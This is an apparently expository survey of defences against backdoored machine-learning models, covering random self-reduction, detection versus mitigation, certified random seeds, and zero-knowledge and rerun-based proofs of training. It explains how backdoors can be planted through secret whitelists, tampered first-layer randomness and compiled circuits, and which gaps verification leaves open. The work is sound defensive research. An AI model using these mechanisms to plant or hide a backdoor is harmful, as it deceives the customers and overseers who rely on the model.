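Smoothing makes neighbouring inputs get similar answers, but those answers can all be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a model to decide which returns to audit. The supplier keeps a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass. This notion of a backdoor is broader than the one in the 2022 paper, because the favoured taxpayer does not have to alter anything.

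The supplier can corrupt the model's answers everywhere around one person's return, so that nearly all the votes from its noisy copies are wrong. This would noticeably reduce accuracy in one dimension, but barely affects it in many dimensions. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1]^100, σ is 0.05, and the model is wrong on a box that extends 0.2 to either side of the target in every coordinate. The box contains fewer than one in 10^39 of all inputs, so no accuracy test will find it, yet about 99% of the target's noisy copies fall inside.

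The defence in the 2024 paper therefore queries the model at points that are each, taken alone, random over the whole input space. To corrupt a large share of those points, an attacker would have to deliver a visibly inaccurate model.

### Rebuilding an answer from random points

Computer scientists developed this technique, random self-reduction, in the 1980s to correct programs that are right on most inputs. Suppose the true function is f(x) = 7x + 3 modulo 101, and the delivered model is correct except at x = 20, where it returns 0 instead of 42. A customer who wants f(20) proceeds as follows:

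1. Pick a random number b between 0 and 100, say 33.
2. Query the model at 20 + b = 53 and 20 + 2b = 86. The answers are 71 and 100.
3. Because f is linear, f(20) = 2f(53) − f(86) = 142 − 100 = 42.

Each of the two queries, taken on its own, is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so the chance that either one is the bad input is at most 2/101. Repeating this with new values of b and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The customer doesn't need to examine the model's answer at 20 or decide whether 20 is suspicious.

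The same method works for polynomials modulo a prime. Along any line, a polynomial of degree D in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree D in one variable, so D + 1 points on a random line through x determine its value at x. Alam and Saalmann show that if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(D + 1)) of all inputs, each round gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3.

### Lines through a space of real numbers

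Arithmetic modulo 101 wraps around, so 20 + b is always a valid input. With real numbers, a random step may leave the valid region or land where the attacker expects it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues handle this for any bounded convex region by drawing a random line through x and picking two points on it so that each point, on its own, is uniformly distributed over the region.

The correct way to pick points along the line strongly favours those near the surface of the ball, where most of the volume is. In 1,000 dimensions, half the volume lies within 0.07% of the radius from the surface, and the inner half of the radius contains only 2^−1000 of the volume. If x is the centre and the points are picked uniformly along the radius, half the queries land in that inner core, which the attacker can corrupt without affecting accuracy.

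The defender then draws a straight line through the model's two answers and extends it back to x. The defender repeats the whole procedure and takes the median of the results. Extending the line magnifies small errors in the answers, because the two points are usually close together and far from x. For example, suppose they lie at distances 8 and 10 from x, and the correct values there are 2.9 and 3.5. The line then gives 0.5 at x. If the model returns 2.91 and 3.49, the result is 0.59, so errors of 0.01 have grown to 0.09. In n dimensions, the magnification is proportional to n.

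The table gives the main results. The number s is a security parameter, and the probability that a guarantee fails is negligible in s. All the results assume that inputs are uniformly distributed.

| True function | How accurate the delivered model must be | What the defender gets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to linear, n inputs | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs | Answer within δ at every input | About s queries, no labelled examples |
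| Linear plus independent noise | Within about δ/n on most inputs | Answer within δ/n^(1/10) at every input, with no systematic bias | Queries and some clean labelled examples |
| Close to a polynomial of degree D | Within δ/(nD²)^D on most inputs, ignoring constants | Answer within δ at every input | About D·s queries, no labelled examples |
| Few large Fourier coefficients, each at least τ | Mean squared error of order τ² | A complete clean model | Polynomial time, with clean labelled examples |

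The first three guarantees are local, meaning the defender cleans one answer at a time. They hold even at inputs the attacker chooses, however much the attacker changed the input and whether or not an error-correcting code protects the signature. Unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker picks the input but not the data distribution, which is closer to what a key holder does.

With 1,000 input variables and a target of δ = 0.1, the defence requires the model to be within 0.000005 of the true function nearly everywhere, and the true function to be equally close to linear. A customer with 1,001 clean examples of such a function could find it by solving linear equations, and would have little need for a supplier. For linear functions, the defence therefore only saves the customer from collecting those examples.

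In the basic version, the attacker can also choose where the answer falls within the permitted error of δ. In the second version, the defender compares the model with clean examples to estimate the bias the attacker has introduced, then subtracts it. This removes the attacker's control over the average but not over the spread. The second version also reduces the magnification from about n to about n^0.9, which is only a factor of two for n = 1,000.

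The problem is much worse with polynomials. For n = 1,000 and degree 3, the magnification is about 7 × 10^11, ignoring constant factors, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. A better algorithm may not help much, since the paper shows that similar magnification is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

### Replacing the whole model

The paper's global method returns a complete new model, so the customer can discard the old one. It applies to functions of n bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. For example, the majority of three bits is

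½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The weights are called Fourier coefficients. The method requires every non-zero coefficient of the true function to be at least τ in absolute value. It has three steps:

1. Query the delivered model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large coefficients without checking all 2^n of them.
2. Discard the model's own coefficients and estimate new ones from clean labelled examples.
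3. Return the weighted sum of the listed parities with the new coefficients.

The attacker can influence only the list made in the first step. The mean squared difference between two functions equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients, so if a model's mean squared error is below τ²/4, each of its coefficients is off by less than τ/2. A cutoff of τ/2 therefore separates the coefficients that belong on the list from those that should be zero, and every model this accurate gives the same list.

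The new model is therefore almost independent of the attacker's choices. Its distribution is within a negligible total variation distance of a fixed "canonical" distribution that depends only on the data, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not hide anything in it.

For decision trees of depth log₂ n, which is 10 when n = 1,024, cleaning a delivered model takes polynomial time if the model is wrong on no more than about 1/n² of inputs, or roughly one in a million for that n. The known general method for learning such functions from random examples is much slower. It takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or about 10^30 for the same n, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

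### What photographs and sentences lack

A customer can use a few labelled examples to check that the delivered model is accurate on average, but must largely trust that the assumption about the true function holds. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no secure mitigator works for every data distribution, so some assumption of this sort is necessary.

Images satisfy the assumption behind smoothing much better than the one behind self-reduction. A slightly noisy photograph of a horse still shows a horse. But moving along a random line through that photograph almost immediately turns it into static, which has no correct label, and no formula connects the labels along the line to the original photograph's label. Real photographs are also far from uniformly distributed over all possible pixel arrays.

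Text is difficult for both methods. The 2022 paper says that similar smoothing theorems hold for inputs made of bits, with random flips as the noise, but a small change to a sentence, such as inserting "not", can reverse its meaning. Self-reduction would need a way to combine a prompt with random text so that the answer to the original prompt can be worked out from the answers to the combinations. Alam and Saalmann leave open whether natural language allows this in any meaningful way and how well such cleaning would work in practice.

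Structured text may allow a simpler remedy. In one of the tax examples in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the key holder gets a fraudulent return approved by changing how the address is written, such as from "East 64th Street" to "E 64th St." The tax authority could convert every address to one standard spelling before giving it to the model. The key holder could then no longer use address spelling to trigger the backdoor, whatever the true function is.

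The 2024 paper is theoretical, and presents its results as preliminary evidence that self-reduction could one day protect real systems.

### Flagging an input or answering it correctly

Gluch and Goldwasser compare mitigation with a different kind of detection, in which the defender tries to recognise adversarial inputs instead of backdoored models. Their game has three rounds. The defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker. The attacker returns an input, or a batch of them. The defender then responds in one of two ways:

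- In defence by detection, the defender either flags the input or lets f's answer stand.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answer with a better one.

In both cases, f must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely, and any unflagged wrong answer counts as a failure.

For classification, either defence can be turned into the other. A detector is already a mitigator that never changes the answer. A mitigator becomes a detector by flagging any input where its answer differs from f's. If f is wrong and the mitigator is right, they must disagree, because only one label is correct. On ordinary inputs both are usually right, so they rarely disagree.

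This argument fails for generative models. Two good models asked for a poem will almost certainly write different ones, so a detector based on disagreement would flag nearly everything.

Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task and prove that it permits mitigation but not detection. Every question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails. For K = 10,000, this takes about 200 rounds, ignoring constants.

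The defender cannot flag these hard questions because half of all ordinary questions are encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker encrypts questions with a key it knows, so it can check each answer and submit the first question that the model gets wrong. This question is only slightly beyond the model's ability, so the defender can answer it using about √K fresh examples (100 here). Detection remains impossible even if the detector can use any polynomial number of examples and the attacker only a constant number.

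The proof relies on three cryptographic tools: strongly unforgeable signatures, short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal only that a claim is true, and a form of encryption that lets anyone compute on encrypted data using only a public identity as the key. The task exists to prove the theorem and does not resemble ordinary text generation. In practice, the result suggests only that a defender who cannot recognise a dangerous prompt may still be able to answer it safely.

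Some tasks allow neither defence. Gluch and Goldwasser describe one in which each input contains a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. On ordinary inputs the two bits match, so a model can read the label from the visible one. An attacker submits an input in which the two bits are chosen independently at random. A defender who cannot break the encryption can neither detect the change nor predict the label better than chance.

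These results do not apply directly to backdoors, because in this game the same party trains the model and defends it. The trainer may also pass private information to the defender, and a customer could not rely on such information from an untrusted supplier. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are still equivalent for classification when the trainer is dishonest. In the linear case of the 2024 paper, mitigation at least still allows detection, because a customer can compare the cleaned answer with the model's own and flag any input on which they differ by more than the permitted error.

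Gluch and Goldwasser also construct a second generative task, which limits computing time instead of examples. In this task, an attacker can fool any fixed model of limited running time, but not a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input. This defender answers without using the published model, so the result does not show that giving an existing model more computing time would make it safe. Experiments on ordinary image classifiers are less encouraging about test-time defences. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a 2022 evaluation by Francesco Croce and colleagues, who attacked several such defences with methods adapted to each one. None of the defences improved on a fixed robust model, and all of them required more computation for each answer.

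## Verifying the training run and its random numbers

A customer who cannot find a backdoor by inspecting a model could ask the trainer to prove that the agreed algorithm produced the model. For random Fourier feature networks, this proof would not rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers and could still give a valid proof.

An ordinary proof of training shows that some choice of random numbers leads from the data to the delivered weights. This is also true of the backdoored network, since honest sampling could have produced the same first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even when the client can see the random numbers.

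### Three ways to certify the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies:

- The client sends the random numbers to the trainer as part of the input.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them properly.
- Several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol of the kind Manuel Blum introduced in 1981.

For the first remedy, the client can send a seed, for example of 256 bits, which the trainer expands with an agreed pseudorandom generator. If training leaves the random layer unchanged, as in random Fourier feature networks and networks with a frozen Gaussian layer, the client needs no proof. It can expand the same seed and compare the result with the delivered weights, which takes almost no computation. If training changes every layer, the initial values no longer appear in the finished model, so the client needs evidence about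 the whole run.

A seed also limits a trainer who picks the random numbers but must prove that they came from the agreed generator, because the trainer can only try seeds until one gives a useful first layer. In a random Fourier feature network with 1,200 units, the probability that a given key would come within 0.001 of the required half turn in every unit is about 10^−3239, so trying seeds is hopeless. Weaker patterns are easier to obtain. In a random ReLU network with 10,000 units, the best of a million seeds would raise the variance along a chosen direction by about 0.07. It is therefore safer if the trainer does not control the seed, just as it is safer if the designers of a cryptographic standard do not control its constants.

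### Commit and reveal

Suppose the bank and the trainer need a random number from 0 to 99. They could each pick a number, add the two and keep the last two digits. But if the bank announces 37 first, a trainer who wants 50 will answer 13. A commitment prevents this:

1. The bank picks 37 and a long random string, hashes them together and sends the trainer the hash.
2. The trainer, who cannot work out 37 from the hash, sends its own number, 85.
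3. The bank reveals 37 and the string, and the trainer checks that they give the hash it received.
4. Both add 37 and 85 to get 122, and keep 22.

The bank cannot switch to another number in step 3 without finding a second input with the same hash. Without the random string, the trainer could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched. As long as one party picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other does. For a real seed, the parties would combine two 256-bit strings in the same way.

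The bank still learns the result first, so it could refuse to reveal a number it dislikes and ask to start again. A few extra draws would not help anyone plant a key, for the reason given above, but the rules should treat a refusal as cheating. With several servers, all commit before any reveals, and one honest server is enough. This arrangement suits a model that the public also relies on, because a client who alone supplied the raw first-layer weights could plant a key in them.

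### Proving that a model is accurate

Certified random numbers do not show that the trainer followed the algorithm. In their 2021 work on "PAC verification", Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff formalised how a verifier could check an untrusted learner's result through an interactive proof, in which the verifier questions the learner (*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, 2024).

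The learner has to show that its model's error is close to the lowest that any rule in an agreed class can achieve. A held-out test cannot show this. If a loan model is wrong on 20% of the test applications, the bank cannot tell whether the trainer did poor work or the applications are hard to predict. For certain classes of Boolean functions, the 2024 paper gives protocols that let a verifier check whether the error is close to the lowest achievable, using fewer resources than learning the function would take.

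This guarantee covers only average error, so a backdoored model could still pass. To rule out a backdoor, the bank needs evidence about the computation that produced the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a trainer correctly trained a particular model on a particular dataset, without revealing either. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the weights, then proves that each update followed from the previous weights.

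Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose the trainer claims that AB = C for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Computing AB directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. The customer can instead pick a random vector r and check that A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, a wrong C has a negligible chance of passing. Proofs for neural networks use a related method called sumcheck, which also works when the matrices are hidden behind commitments. For functions such as exponentials, the trainer proves that every input-output pair appears in a public table.

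*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical proofs of training, but only for logistic regression. *zkDL* (2023) and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) covered neural networks with ten million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices.

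| Work | What the trainer proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A logistic regression training run | about 1,000 | under 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation |
| *zkDL* | One update on 64 examples | 10 million | under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One update on 16 examples | 10 million | 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA update on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments |

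The two systems for ten-million-parameter networks differ partly because they handle different architectures. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also combine the proofs of successive updates into one proof, which the customer can check in 130 milliseconds regardless of the length of the run.

*VeriLoRA* takes the random starting values of the added matrices as an input, so its proof covers what happens to those values but not where they came from. An attacker who tampers with the random numbers exploits this gap. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA update. That figure is hard to judge because the model size is unreported, according to the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

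Xia and colleagues report that proving a LoRA update takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. Proving is slower because graphics processors are built for low-precision arithmetic, while the proofs use large integers modulo a prime. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one update allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so it fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only by handling one layer at a time.

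*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer system with "proof of training" in its title, avoids this overhead by proving a model's test score instead of its training run. The trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor picks test sequences, then proves the model's score on them. The paper reports times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, though these are sums of separately measured operations. Committing first stops the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but a backdoored model would still pass a held-out test like this one.

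Frontier training is far beyond any of these systems. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, is about 30 times the size of the largest model in the table. Its training run used 16,384 processors and cost roughly $100 million. If a proof cost 1,000 times as much as the training run, it would cost $100 billion. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* cites an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times for proofs of this kind, which would bring the cost to $50 trillion.

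### Rerunning the training

Repeating the training takes far less computation than proving it. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier reruns some of the segments between them. Its designers wanted to show that a model's owner had trained it, and argued that faking the checkpoints would take as much computation as training honestly. Later work found a counterexample. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep networks train.

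Spot checks are also a poor defence against backdoors. Suppose a run has a million updates and the verifier reruns 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The verifier will almost certainly catch a trainer who falsified 1% of the updates, but has only a 0.1% chance of catching one who edited the weights once, between two updates. One edit is enough to insert a compiled circuit.

*Verde* (2025) has several trainers run the same program instead. If two of them return different models, they compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the interval each time, to find where they first disagreed. This takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million updates. A referee then recomputes only the disputed step. Only one trainer needs to be honest, but the customer has to pay for at least two runs. The total overhead stays below a factor of ten.

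All of these methods need honest reruns to give the same result, but they often don't. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies build up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that two types of processor can produce different weights from the same seed and the same order of data. In its method, the trainer sends the auditor extra information to remove the discrepancies. *Verde* instead fixes the order of operations. A verifier who tolerated small differences would leave room for deliberate changes of the same size.

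### A design for frontier runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed combining reruns with proofs. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the architecture and the initial weights. During training, the developer's processors hash intermediate results at every update, while independent devices record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks updates to challenge. The developer reruns them and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the earlier hashes, using the processors' actual floating-point arithmetic.

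This would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. Storing the weights after each of the last 100 updates would take 81 terabytes. The cost estimate assumes that developers do not split single layers across processors. When they do, the available method for making the results repeatable reduces communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

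Nobody has built the system. Its designers think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, and their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token. Hashing the initial weights prevents the developer from changing them later but does not show that they are random. To rule out a backdoor planted in the first layer, the developer would also have to prove that the weights came from a seed it did not choose.

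### Which backdoors each remedy would stop

The table assumes that the customer specified an honest algorithm and supplied clean data, and that the proof covers every update.

| Backdoor | Proof of training, with random numbers from the trainer | Certified random numbers, without a proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Hidden check in an obfuscated network | Stops it if the proof includes the obfuscation | Does not stop it |
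| Hash circuit compiled into a transformer | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Random Fourier features or random ReLU units | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Sparse direction hidden in added noise | Stops it unless the noise is part of honest training | Does not stop it |
| Strengthened direction in learned features | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Frozen random first layer | Does not stop it | Stops it |

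If customers accept added noise as part of honest training, they need both remedies, because the trainer could hide the sparse direction in the random numbers used for the noise. Certifying a frozen first layer would also prevent honest trainers from planting a secret key there to show later that they had trained the model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training does not check the data, so a trainer that collected the data can poison some of the examples and then train on them exactly as promised. Akgül and colleagues have the trainer commit to a list of data sources and licences, which makes it harder to change the data later but does not show that the examples are clean.

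The trainer may also choose the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this the more serious problem, because verified delegation only helps a client who needs computing power and already knows what to run. A client who hires a trainer for its expertise could receive a valid proof that the trainer correctly ran a procedure that plants a backdoor. Keeping the architecture private, as the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does, makes this worse because customers could not check for themselves that it contains no signature verifier.

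Many customers start from public weights that someone else trained without keeping a suitable record. *VeriLoRA* treats those weights as fixed inputs, so a backdoor in them can pass into the fine-tuned model without affecting the proof. No later proof can replace the missing record, so the customer would have to trust the original developer or retrain from scratch.

Regulators have set thresholds for a much simpler fact about training, the amount of computation used. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10^26 until its revocation in 2025. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, enforcement under both has relied on developers' own reports. Even a verified count of operations would not reveal a backdoor planted in the random numbers, because planting it does not change the amount of training.
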